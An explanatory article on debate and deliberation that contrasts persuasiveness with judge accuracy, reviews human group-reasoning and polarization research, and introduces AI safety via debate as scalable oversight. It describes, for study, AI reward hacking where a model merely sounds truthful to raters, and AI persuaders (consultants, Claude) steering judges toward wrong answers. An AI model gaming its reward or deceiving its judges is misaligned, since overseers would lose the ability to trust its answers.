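# Debate and deliberation as ways of changing minds: persuasion, accuracy and the oversight of AI

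## Persuading a person and making that person more accurate

Debate and deliberation are ways of deciding what to believe by exchanging arguments. In a debate, speakers defend opposing answers and someone else chooses between them. In deliberation, people discuss their own views with each other and may revise them. In a criminal trial, the lawyers debate in front of the jury, which then deliberates. Since 2018, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have also studied debate as a way to check the work of AI systems that have more knowledge than the people checking them.

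An exchange of arguments can change a listener's mind without making the listener's belief more accurate, so the two effects need separate measures. *Persuasiveness* is how often, or how far, a speaker moves listeners towards the position the speaker argues for, whether or not it is true. *Judge accuracy* is the share of questions that the judge (the person or model that decides) ends up answering correctly. Speakers usually want to be persuasive, but anyone who has to rely on the verdict wants the judge to be accurate.

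### Reasons and manipulation

A speaker can persuade a listener by giving good reasons or by exploiting the listener's weaknesses. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use "persuasion" for any influence on belief or action that the listener could in theory resist. They define rational persuasion as supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the listener's decision-making. Deception is the special case in which the speaker instils a false belief. Coercion, which relies on threats or other irresistible incentives, falls outside persuasion.

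Some writers use "persuasion" more narrowly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves it for giving reasons that people can inspect and reject. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, describes both usages and gives a practical justification for the broader one, which is that people or AI systems instructed to change somebody's opinion will probably mix such reasons with other methods. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body. Persuasiveness as defined above includes any change of opinion the coach produces, by either method.

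Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three groups. Some theorists hold that manipulation bypasses reason, often by staying hidden, but guilt trips and nagging are easy to notice. Others treat it as trickery, which fits Iago's manipulation of Othello but not peer pressure. A third group treats it as pressure short of coercion, though most of them claim this only about *some* manipulation. A definition that requires meeting any one of these accounts covers more cases, but leaves unclear why they should all be called manipulation.

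A listener who knows that a speaker used only reasons still doesn't know whether the conclusion is correct, and a better definition would not remove this difficulty. Honest reasons can lead to a false belief when the evidence is incomplete. For example, a parent might accept sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal when nobody knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Manipulation can also lead someone to the right choice, as when a surgeon cites a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate to steer a patient into an operation that really is best, though whether this counts as manipulation is disputed. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) considers a harder case, in which the speaker's reasons are false, and doubts that this is rational persuasion at all.

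### One question in three formats

Rome is about one degree of latitude farther north than New York, but New York's colder winters make it tempting to think the opposite.

In *consultancy*, a single speaker, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. Suppose a coin toss assigns the consultant the wrong answer, that New York is farther north than Rome. She truthfully describes snowstorms in Manhattan and orange trees in Rome, and if the judge asks for the latitudes, she can change the subject. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) uses this format as an experimental baseline, with a 50% chance that the consultant has to defend the wrong answer.

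In a *debate*, a second speaker argues for Rome before the same judge. He replies that winter cold depends on winds and the sea as well as on latitude, and he cites an atlas that puts Rome at 41.9 degrees north and New York at 40.7. The New York debater has to explain away these latitudes before the judge decides. In another version of debate, one speaker proposes an answer and the other criticises it.

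*Deliberation* has no outside judge, and its result is whatever the participants believe at the end. Suppose four friends each write down an answer and then talk it over. One remembers the atlas, another changes his mind on hearing about it, and a third, who answered Rome at first, may let a confident friend talk her out of it.

If the debaters have the atlas and the judge does not, there is an *information asymmetry* between them. Michael and colleagues created one by letting the debaters read a science-fiction story and quote short passages from it, while the judge saw only the arguments and the quotations. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of material with AI debaters. Fiction is useful because the judge is unlikely to know the answer beforehand. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues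 ran, the judge's *prior belief*, held before hearing any argument, was between 45% and 55% for each answer. Most of these judges were therefore unlike a judge who already feels sure that New York is farther north.

### Judging work that one cannot check

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. AI companies turn the model into an assistant through further training, including *reinforcement learning*. The model produces answers, each answer receives a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In the common version, people rate or rank the answers, and a second model trained to predict their judgments supplies the reward.

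This trains the model towards whatever the raters approve of. Michael and colleagues point out that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model may only *sound* truthful. That would be *reward hacking*, in which a model in training learns to score well by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task. As models improve, raters are likely to meet more answers they cannot judge. For example, they cannot check a summary of ten thousand pages without reading the pages, or find the gap in a proof they cannot follow.

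*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor evaluate the work of a stronger AI system. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Consultancy is the baseline that such methods have to improve on. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst-case version of training on human ratings, with one untrustworthy expert and a non-expert who has to decide alone.

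### How the two numbers come apart

The formula below is this text's own arithmetic, although Khan and colleagues also average consultancy accuracy over right and wrong assignments. There are two possible answers, and the consultant defends the true one half the time. Let p_T be the probability that the judge accepts the consultant's answer when it is right, and p_F the probability that the judge accepts it when it is wrong. Persuasiveness is the average of the two:

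persuasiveness = (p_T + p_F) / 2

A judge facing a truthful consultant ends up correct by accepting the answer, with probability p_T. A judge facing a consultant who defends the wrong answer ends up correct by rejecting it, with probability 1 − p_F. Each situation makes up half the cases, so

judge accuracy = p_T / 2 + (1 − p_F) / 2 = 1/2 + (p_T − p_F) / 2

Persuasiveness depends on the sum of two probabilities, the chance that a consultant convinces the judge when right and the chance when wrong. Accuracy depends on the difference between them. Suppose a consultant is right half the time and convinces the judge 70% of the time when right and 50% when wrong. Persuasiveness and accuracy are then both 60%. If a stronger consultant raises those chances to 90% and 80%, persuasiveness rises to 85% but accuracy falls to 55%, hardly better than a coin toss. Accuracy falls because the stronger consultant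 gains 20 points when defending truths and 30 when defending falsehoods.

A consultant's persuasiveness also limits the judge's accuracy. If a consultant is 85% persuasive, the judge can be at most 65% accurate, because even a consultant who convinces the judge every time when right must also do so 70% of the time when wrong (p_F = 70%). At 100% persuasiveness, accuracy is exactly 50%. With a perfect judge, who accepts every true answer and no false ones, any consultant is 50% persuasive.

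All this assumes that the consultant is wrong half the time. If the consultant is right nine times in ten, the judge is correct in 68% of cases with the mild consultant and 83% with the strong one. The judge does equally well with either when the consultant is right 60% of the time. Persuasive skill is therefore a benefit in a mostly reliable adviser, but someone who cannot check the adviser's work may not know how reliable the adviser is.

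Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested a similar set-up with real people. Quiz takers, who earned money for correct answers, answered ten two-choice questions while chatting with a persuader. The persuader was either a person paid for successful persuasion or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The table shows the formula's results for the study's acceptance rates, beside those for the two invented cases.

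| Who argues | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Persuasiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild consultant (invented) | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Strong consultant (invented) | 90% | 80% | 85% | 55% |
| Paid humans (Liu and colleagues) | 85.1% | 35.4% | 60.2% | 74.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Liu and colleagues) | 88.6% | 45.7% | 67.1% | 71.5% |

Claude was more persuasive than the humans, by about 3 points when it argued for the truth and about 10 when it argued against it. By the formula, its listeners end up less accurate than the humans' listeners.

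A less persuasive adviser can also leave people more accurate. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4, a 2023 model, as a consultant, it convinced judges 74% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 13% when it argued for the wrong one, an average of 43.5%. Human consultants were much better at deceiving judges, convincing them of the wrong answer 40% of the time. Judges were correct in 80% of sessions with GPT-4 and 74% of sessions with humans, but this difference could be due to chance because there were only 76 sessions with GPT-4 and 96 with humans.

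Debate changes the calculation because a win for one side is a loss for the other. If the judge accepts the right answer with probability p_T, and the wrong one with probability 1 − p_T, the accuracy formula reduces to p_T, the share of debates that the correct side wins. When two equally skilled speakers swap sides, each wins half of the debates on average, however eloquent both become. Extra skill on both sides affects accuracy only through the *truth advantage*, which is how much more likely a speaker is to win when arguing for the correct side than an equally skilled speaker on the wrong side. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues collected, judges were right 84% of the time, so the correct side led by 68 percentage points (84 minus 16).

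The debater arguing for the correct answer does not necessarily win more often. If the debater arguing for the wrong answer wins six debates out of ten, the judge is right in only four, which is worse than flipping a coin. A skilled debater may also win with the wrong answer against a weaker opponent. Khan and colleagues therefore had each pair of debaters swap answers and averaged the results before ranking the debaters by *Elo rating*, a skill score used in chess and computed from wins and losses.

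### Two ways to measure a changed mind

Most trials of AI persuasion measure a shift in agreement. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their belief about a topic in public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, chat with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, and then rate their belief again. A control group turned over information cards instead. Both the model and the cards favoured one side, so the comparison measures what conversation adds to one-sided information. This is a stricter test than a comparison with a control group that received no information. In one large British trial of this general kind, Simon reports an average shift of about 10 points.

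A 10-point shift counts the same whether it moves a listener toward the truth or away from it. If she puts "Rome lies farther north than New York", which is true, at 40, an advocate for Rome who brings her to 50 and an advocate for New York who brings her to 30 both score 10. Many policy questions have no answer key. The scale also doesn't separate reasons from tricks. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative" because the change may come from either.

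Researchers can instead ask questions with known answers and compare people's accuracy before and after the exchange, or with and without it. Liu and colleagues did the latter. Quiz takers working alone got 70.2% right. They got 82.4% right when Claude argued for the correct answer and 55.1% when it argued for a wrong one. With human persuaders, the figures were 78.0% and 62.4%. Averaged over both directions, accuracy was about 69% with Claude and 70% with humans, so persuaders who argued for the correct answer half the time left people about as accurate as they would have been with no help. These rates come from a separate tabulation and don't exactly match the acceptance rates above, though the order is the same. The results for people working alone also show how much apparent persuasion can consist of answers people would have chosen anyway, since a persuader who typed nothing would have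 had the right answer accepted about 70% of the time and the wrong one about 30%.

Accuracy counts a hesitant guess the same as a firm conviction. Michael and colleagues had judges state a probability, and scored them as log₂ of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, although the consultancy judges were right 74% of the time. Even without the length penalty, the consultancy judges did no better than someone who always said 50%. Giving the correct answer a probability of 5% loses a judge more than four points, so a few confident mistakes can cancel the gains from being right on most questions.

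## When argument among people corrects mistakes, and when it does not

People can do far better on a problem when they discuss it than when they work alone, but discussion can also make a group more certain of a mistake. Much depends on whether a member who has the right answer can show the others that it is right.

### Biased speakers, careful listeners

Psychologists have found since the 1960s that people make many mistakes on simple logical tasks. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) explain these mistakes with their *argumentative theory of reasoning*. They define reasoning as weighing explicit reasons for a conclusion, as opposed to reaching it by intuition. They argue that this ability evolved mainly because it lets people convince each other and judge each other's attempts to convince, and that better private judgment is a side benefit.

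According to the theory, people gain a great deal from what others tell them, but a speaker may be mistaken or dishonest. Listeners who believed only those they already trusted would miss much that is true. In an argument, the speaker starts from premises the listener already accepts and shows that it would be inconsistent to hold them and deny the conclusion. The listener can check that connection without trusting the speaker, and so can accept true claims from people they don't already trust.

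A speaker therefore needs support for her own view, and Mercier and Sperber expect her to show *confirmation bias* (also called myside bias), the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes. A listener needs to avoid false beliefs, so he should be able to tell strong arguments from weak ones. Mercier and Sperber cite experiments on both roles. People who had to defend a view on, say, the causes of school failure rarely thought of objections to it. But when mock jurors had reached a verdict and then heard a different one, nearly all could argue against the new one. In the listener's role, students who would have to sit a proposed new exam responded far more to data about graduate admissions than to a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should suffer the same exams.

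Listeners check reasons carefully only when the answer matters to them. Mercier and Sperber accept that an empty reason can persuade people when little is at stake, but in one well-known experiment this effect mostly disappeared when the stakes were higher.

On this account, group members who disagree can divide the work, with each looking for arguments on one side and the others looking for faults in those arguments. Someone thinking alone finds plenty of supporting arguments but has nobody to look for the faults.

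### The four-card problem

The best-known test is the psychologist Peter Wason's *selection task*. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and are told that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

Most people choose the A, or the A and the 4. Turning over the 4 is useless, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant behind an even number. The 7 matters, because a vowel behind it would break the rule. The correct choice is the A and the 7.

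In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students working alone solved the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, compared with 70% to 80% of small groups, depending on the set-up. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) lists smaller gains from two later studies, from 9% to 50% in one and from 20% to 63% in the other.

Groups do better than individuals partly because only one member needs to see the answer. Researchers say that *truth wins* when a member who has understood the problem convinces the rest of the group. If 9% of people can solve the task alone, a group of five has about a 38% chance (1 − 0.91⁵) of including at least one solver. If truth always won and groups had no other way to find the answer, they would therefore succeed about 38% of the time. Moshman and Geil's groups did roughly twice as well, so some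 of them probably found an answer that no member had at the start. Mercier and Sperber say this can happen when several members are each partly right and the group keeps the correct parts.

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested whether group members who are right persuade the others simply by sounding more confident. Forty-two students in Paris solved three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. It is tempting to answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. To take confidence out of the exchange, the researchers had students read a single printed argument from an earlier participant after each problem. Students who were wrong read an argument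 for the correct answer on 40 occasions and switched to it on 18 of them (45%). Students who were right read an argument for the wrong answer on 35 occasions, and none switched.

That is a much better record than the one for Liu and colleagues' quiz takers, whom Claude often talked into wrong answers. A listener can check an answer to the bat-and-ball problem by redoing the sum, but can't check an unfamiliar fact just by thinking about it.

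Trouche and colleagues then checked that the students were following the logic and not the wording. They used a puzzle in which Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say there is no way to tell, because nobody knows whether Linda is married. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Among 166 online participants who gave the usual wrong answer, 39% switched after reading one argument, and nearly all of those could then explain the answer correctly. The people who had been most confident switched about as often as the rest. In a control experiment, the researchers changed the question so that the same argument supported a wrong answer. It persuaded only one of the 26 people who had been right.

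The researchers also had Swiss students discuss the puzzle face to face. Only 22% of the students solved it alone, but 14 of 22 groups solved it after discussion. Eleven of the groups had at least one member who had already found the answer, and all eleven adopted it. In five of them, a single member with the right answer persuaded companions who all shared the same wrong answer. The other three successful groups found the answer even though every member had started out wrong.

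### What makes an answer demonstrable

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin arranged group tasks on a scale of *demonstrability*, the extent to which someone who has the right answer can prove it to the others. *Intellective* tasks, such as arithmetic problems, are at one end because they have a provably correct answer. *Judgmental* tasks, such as questions of taste or policy, are at the other end because there is no generally accepted way to prove an answer.

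Laughlin and Ellis set out four conditions in 1986 for a group member with the right answer to convince the others. The members must agree on a system of ideas, such as arithmetic, for settling the question. They must have enough information to solve it. Those who are wrong must know the system well enough to recognise the correct solution, and the member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to show it to them.

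The bat-and-ball problem easily meets all four conditions. Friends who have an atlas can demonstrate whether Rome is farther north than New York, but without one they lack the information, and the most confident of them may decide the answer.

Group members can fail to meet these conditions even in arithmetic. Trouche and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. In other experiments, people who were alone in having the right answer sometimes kept quiet because they were unsure of it. Trouche and colleagues chose problems on which argument was most likely to beat confidence, so their own results are closer to a best case than to an average one. In a workplace, people may have other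 reasons to stay quiet. Nate Meikle, who studies demonstrability in teams, says in the University of Kansas' *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022) that a person may want to please the boss more than to get the answer right.

People in a group can also overlook a mistake because they share a belief. Massolo and colleagues asked 239 Argentinian students, about half of them in groups of three to five, whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed logically. One argument started from the premises that no writers are actresses and that some famous women are actresses, and concluded that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true but does not follow, because the premises would still hold if every writer were a famous woman. Groups did better overall, with 6.1 correct answers out of eight compared with 5.7 for people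 working alone. But on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, groups were right about 50% of the time and individuals about 61%. The researchers counted every group member as a separate observation although each group gave one joint answer, so this difference is less certain than their statistics suggest. It fits the argumentative theory, since nobody has a motive to attack an argument whose conclusion everyone believes. Judges who deliberate together after a debate between AI systems would also risk accepting a bad argument because they all believe its conclusion.

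Argument sometimes fails to correct a mistake because nobody has the necessary information yet. Mercier and Sperber give the example of the geologists who rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the early twentieth century. In Mercier and Sperber's view, the geologists were wrong because of the state of knowledge at the time, when the best available arguments were against the theory, and not because they reasoned poorly.

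### Objections to the theory

Few of the theory's critics dispute that groups do well on problems whose answers can be shown to be correct. The critics doubt that this success, or confirmation bias, shows what reasoning evolved to do.

Mercier and Sperber treat confirmation bias as a sign that reasoning evolved for persuading others. The bias would be strong evidence for this if it appeared only when people reason, but Michel (2020), in *Confirmation bias without rhyme or reason*, argues that it also appears outside reasoning, which suggests a more general cause. Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, points out that a tendency to persuade others of one's own beliefs can evolve only if it benefits the persuader. He objects that Mercier and Sperber never adequately argue that it does. A person clearly gains when others believe something useful to her, such as that she is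 a good hunter, but it is harder to see what she gains when they share her opinion about tomorrow's weather.

Peters (2020) argues in *What Is the Function of Confirmation Bias?* that the bias has another benefit, because people who hold on to a belief can influence others and their surroundings until the belief comes true. For instance, a teacher convinced that a pupil is gifted may give him the attention that makes him gifted.

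Other critics accept more of the theory. Sterelny (2018), in *Why reason?*, finds the evolutionary argument persuasive but doubts that the mind contains a specialised module for reasons. Dutilh Novaes (2018), in *The enduring enigma of reason*, also disputes that such a module exists, and denies that myside bias is an adaptation. She suggests looking at how social and cultural surroundings shape the way people produce and assess arguments. If she is right, a courtroom or a scientific seminar may owe its success more to its rules than to an inborn talent for argument.

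There is also evidence that groups can learn without arguing face to face. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, replaced discussion of the selection task with auctions in which participants competed for money. People learned as much from the auctions as from ordinary group discussion, which the researchers attributed to feedback from the payoffs and the pooling of information.

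Stubbornness may sometimes help a group. *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* describes computer models in which groups with moderate confirmation bias do better than groups with none. When members are slow to give up their opinions, the group keeps testing options that it would otherwise drop too early. However, the simulated members keep receiving evidence about which option is better, and people in many real disagreements do not.

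### Discussion of political questions

Political questions usually combine facts with values, so the members of a group may not agree on what would settle them. If no one can demonstrate which answer is correct, the outcome depends more on who takes part and which arguments they bring.

In *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes how people often come out of a group discussion with a more extreme version of the view they already tended to hold. If most members favour a tax cut, they will mostly offer arguments for it, and each will hear some new ones. People also adjust their positions to stay in good standing with the group, and grow more confident when others agree with them.

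David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested this in Colorado (*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, 2007). Small groups from Boulder, a liberal city, and separate groups from Colorado Springs, a conservative one, discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the Boulder residents were more liberal and the Colorado Springs residents more conservative, even in their anonymous answers. Because they moved in opposite directions, the residents of at least one city moved further from the correct answer on any question that has one. The range of opinion within most groups also narrowed.

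Mercier and Sperber reply that this kind of polarization occurs in artificial situations, where people have to debate although they already agree. They point out that when group members disagree at the start, discussion often brings them closer together. But people who already agree also choose to talk politics together, in party branches and online groups, so the situation is not all that artificial.

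*Deliberative polling*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, aims to avoid this outcome. Organisers survey a random sample of the population and invite those people to a meeting. Participants receive a briefing that advisers with opposing views have checked for balance. They discuss the issues in small mixed groups, where a trained moderator keeps anyone from dominating, and they question experts with competing views. The groups don't have to reach a decision. At the end, each participant answers the survey questions again in private.

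In September 2019, more than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend near Dallas at a deliberative poll called *America in One Room*. They discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy, while a control group answered the same questions without attending. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin and colleagues, 2021) reports large movements towards the middle. The share of Republicans who supported making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the country fell from about 80% to about 40%. The share of Democrats who supported giving every newborn child a government bond fell from about 60% to about 20%. Republicans and Democrats also came to feel more warmly towards each other.

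The groups in Dallas differed from those in Colorado in several ways, so we cannot tell from comparing the two events which difference mattered. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä separated some of these conditions in a Finnish experiment, *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), by grouping people with similar views on immigration but giving them background information, rules for discussion and a moderator. These groups did not polarize, and participants who had been hostile to immigration became somewhat more tolerant. Mixed membership therefore does not seem necessary to prevent polarization when the other safeguards are in place, at least on one issue in one country.

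The middle position can be wrong, so opinions that move towards it do not necessarily become more accurate. Deliberative polls give some evidence about accuracy, since organisers often include factual questions and participants usually answer more of them correctly afterwards. But participants also read a briefing and listen to experts, and they might have learned as much without arguing with anyone. On the policy questions, the best evidence for the new opinions is the quality of the process, above all whether the briefing was balanced. A slanted briefing could also produce large changes of opinion, even in a very civil discussion.

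### Debaters who convince themselves

People in a deliberative poll give their own views, but the organisers of a debating competition assign sides at random. Researchers can therefore see how arguing for a side affects the speaker.

*Self-Persuasion* (2022), by Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele, reports field experiments at international debating competitions, where debaters were randomly assigned a side. The researchers asked experienced debaters about facts relevant to the motion and about the strength of their side's case, and paid them for accurate answers on the facts. With random assignment, the two sides should have held similar beliefs on average. Instead, debaters leaned towards the facts that suited their side and were too confident in their position. Neither an hour of exchanging arguments with the other side nor a tenfold increase in the payment for accuracy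 removed the effect. The effects were smaller than in earlier laboratory studies, but these debaters had long practice in arguing for either side.

This confirmation bias arises from a task rather than from a prior conviction. A speaker's sincerity is therefore weak evidence that the speaker is right. A consultant assigned by coin toss to defend New York may half believe her case by the time she meets the judge, and a judge who looks for signs of lying may find none. A debate can still work if the judge attends to the arguments rather than to how strongly the speakers believe them. Leaving the two advocates to discuss the question and decide it themselves is less promising.

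### Debates before voters and audiences

Caroline Le Pennec and Vincent Pons (2023), in *How do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, looked for the effects of 56 televised election debates, using surveys from 62 elections in ten countries. Respondents said before the election how they planned to vote and reported afterwards how they had voted. If a debate helps voters make up their minds, people first surveyed just after it should stick to their stated choice more often than people first surveyed just before it. Le Pennec and Pons found no such difference.

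Between 17% and 29% of the voters studied settled on their final choice in the last two months of the campaign, but the debates did not seem to be the reason. That finding is an average over many debates, and a single debate can still matter a great deal. Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 presidential election less than a month after debating poorly against Donald Trump, largely under pressure from his own party. Neither result is much evidence about whether debate makes voters' judgments more accurate, because an election has no correct answer to score them against. A candidate's skill in debate may also be a poor guide to how well he or she would govern.

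Some public debates measure persuasion directly. At the Munk Debates in Toronto, the audience votes on the motion before and after the debate, and the side that increases its share of the vote wins. In June 2023 the motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Support fell from 67% to 64%, so the opponents won, although most of the audience still supported the motion.

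A vote of this kind measures a net change, which can hide larger movements. A three-point fall might mean that three people in a hundred changed sides, or that 20 left the majority and 17 joined it. The scoring also favours the side that starts behind. A side with 67% support can gain at most 33 points, while its opponents can gain 67. There is no control group, so we can't tell how opinion would have moved if the audience had only thought about the question. People who buy tickets may have firmer views than most, and partisans can help their side by pretending to be undecided in the first vote.

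Within these limits, the votes can show what sort of arguing succeeds. Justine Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, analysed transcripts of debates that audiences had decided in this way. The winners tended to take up their opponents' points during the discussion, while the losers kept promoting their own. This is mildly encouraging, because listeners learn more about an argument when they hear somebody answer it. But a debater can answer an opponent's points effectively and still be defending the wrong side. Testing whether being right helps a side win would require motions with known answers, which organisers of public debates seldom choose.

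### An AI mediator

A mediator tries to find a position that all sides can accept. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI system to do this and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it the *Habermas Machine* after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that fair and rational discussion makes political decisions legitimate.

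The system works with small groups whose members need not talk to each other. Each member writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model uses these opinions to draft several possible group statements. A second model, trained on people's ratings of earlier statements, predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select a winner. The members then write criticisms of the winning statement, and the system repeats the process with the criticisms added to produce a revised statement.

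Across the experiments, which involved 5,734 participants in Britain, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were fellow participants, not professionals, so the result does not show that the system outperforms an experienced mediator. Group members' views often moved closer together during the exercise. The successful statements followed the majority but also took account of dissenting views. The researchers obtained similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

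These are successes at reaching agreement, which is a different aim from accuracy. The Habermas Machine picks the statement it predicts the members will rank highest, and that prediction does not factor in whether the statement is true. Suppose five people all wrongly believe that New York is farther north than Rome. A mediator that does this job perfectly will write a clear and fair statement of that false belief, and they will endorse it. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, and its developers acknowledge that the quality of the result depends on the information people bring.

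Agreement is a reasonable goal for many political questions, because people who have to live under the same rules may need a compromise even if none of them thinks it is the best answer. In some cases, agreement is also evidence of truth. In the groups that solved the puzzle about Linda, a member who knew the answer could prove it, and a member who was wrong could follow the proof. When a group agrees because a mediator has found acceptable wording, nobody has had to prove that the answer is correct.

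## Debate between AI systems before a judge: the proposal and its premises

A group can easily settle the Linda puzzle because the whole proof fits in two sentences. But people will want to ask advanced AI systems questions whose full justification is far too long for anyone to read. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate game designed for such questions.

### The debate game

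The simplest version has five steps:

1. Two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each of them states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction to reward whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gains exactly as much as the loser loses, which makes the game *zero-sum*.

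Training uses *self-play*, in which a model debates a copy of itself and the judge's verdict determines the reward. Amanda Askell, who described the method in a talk in London in 2018, could not rule out needing millions or tens of millions of short interactions with people. Because training requires so many verdicts, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict them and replace the judge in most debates. After training, users can skip the debate and take the model's opening answer, since the model should have learned to open with an answer it can defend.

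Unlike in a debating competition, nobody in this game has to defend a wrong answer, and Alice and Bob may even give the same answer. A debater wins by refuting just one of the opponent's points, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for every argument they leave unanswered.

### One path through a tree of claims

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on vacation, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. The judge likes warm places, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that Bali is impossible because the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The judge would have made a mistake if she had decided as soon as she heard about the passport problem, even though it seemed decisive. The debate should end only when one side has nothing left to say that could change her mind.

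The possible arguments and replies form a tree that branches at every turn, and a debate follows only one path through it. Alice and Bob, for example, never mentioned prices or beaches. One path is still good evidence about the whole tree if both debaters are strong, because the loser would have taken another branch if it led to a win. Similarly, a beginner can watch one game of Go between two professionals, count the score at the end, and learn which of them is probably stronger without understanding the moves.

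Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are in a given range, which shows how little the judge may have to check. There are six primes from 0 to 15 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says there are seven. She must give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven. At least one of them is then wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in turn, and they go on until they reach a single number:

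- 0 to 15: seven primes
  - 0 to 7: four primes
  - 8 to 15: three primes (Bob disputes this)
    - 8 to 11: one prime
    - 12 to 15: two primes (Bob disputes this)
      - 12 to 13: one prime
      - 14 to 15: one prime (Bob disputes this)
        - 14: not prime
        - 15: prime (Bob disputes this, and the judge checks it)

The judge adds two small numbers at each step and then tests whether 15 is prime. It equals 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Nobody checks the halves that Bob didn't challenge. Narrowing the list to one number takes four halvings for sixteen numbers and about twenty for a million. Alice could not have escaped by choosing different false counts, because if two counts add up to a false total, at least one of them is false. If she had given the right total and the right counts, Bob could not have won.

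### Why a weak judge can be enough in theory

*Computational complexity theory* classifies problems by how fast the time or memory a computer needs grows as the problems get bigger. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. Theorists consider this manageable, unlike exponential growth, where each extra digit in the question can double the work. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and ask which questions it can settle with different kinds of help.

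| What the judge does | Kind of AI training it resembles | Questions it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | Imitating human answers | P: solvable in polynomial time |
| Checks a proposed solution | Learning from human approval | NP: a solution takes only polynomial time to check |
| Judges a debate of polynomial length | Debate | PSPACE: solvable with a polynomial amount of memory |

PSPACE allows computations that take exponentially long, because a computer can reuse its memory. For example, it can count the primes with up to *n* binary digits by testing all 2ⁿ numbers one by one and keeping only a running total. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

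Debate reaches PSPACE because any yes-or-no question in that class can be rewritten as a question about a game. Is there a statement Alice can make such that, whatever Bob replies, there is a further statement she can make, and so on, until a simple check comes out in her favour? In symbols:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

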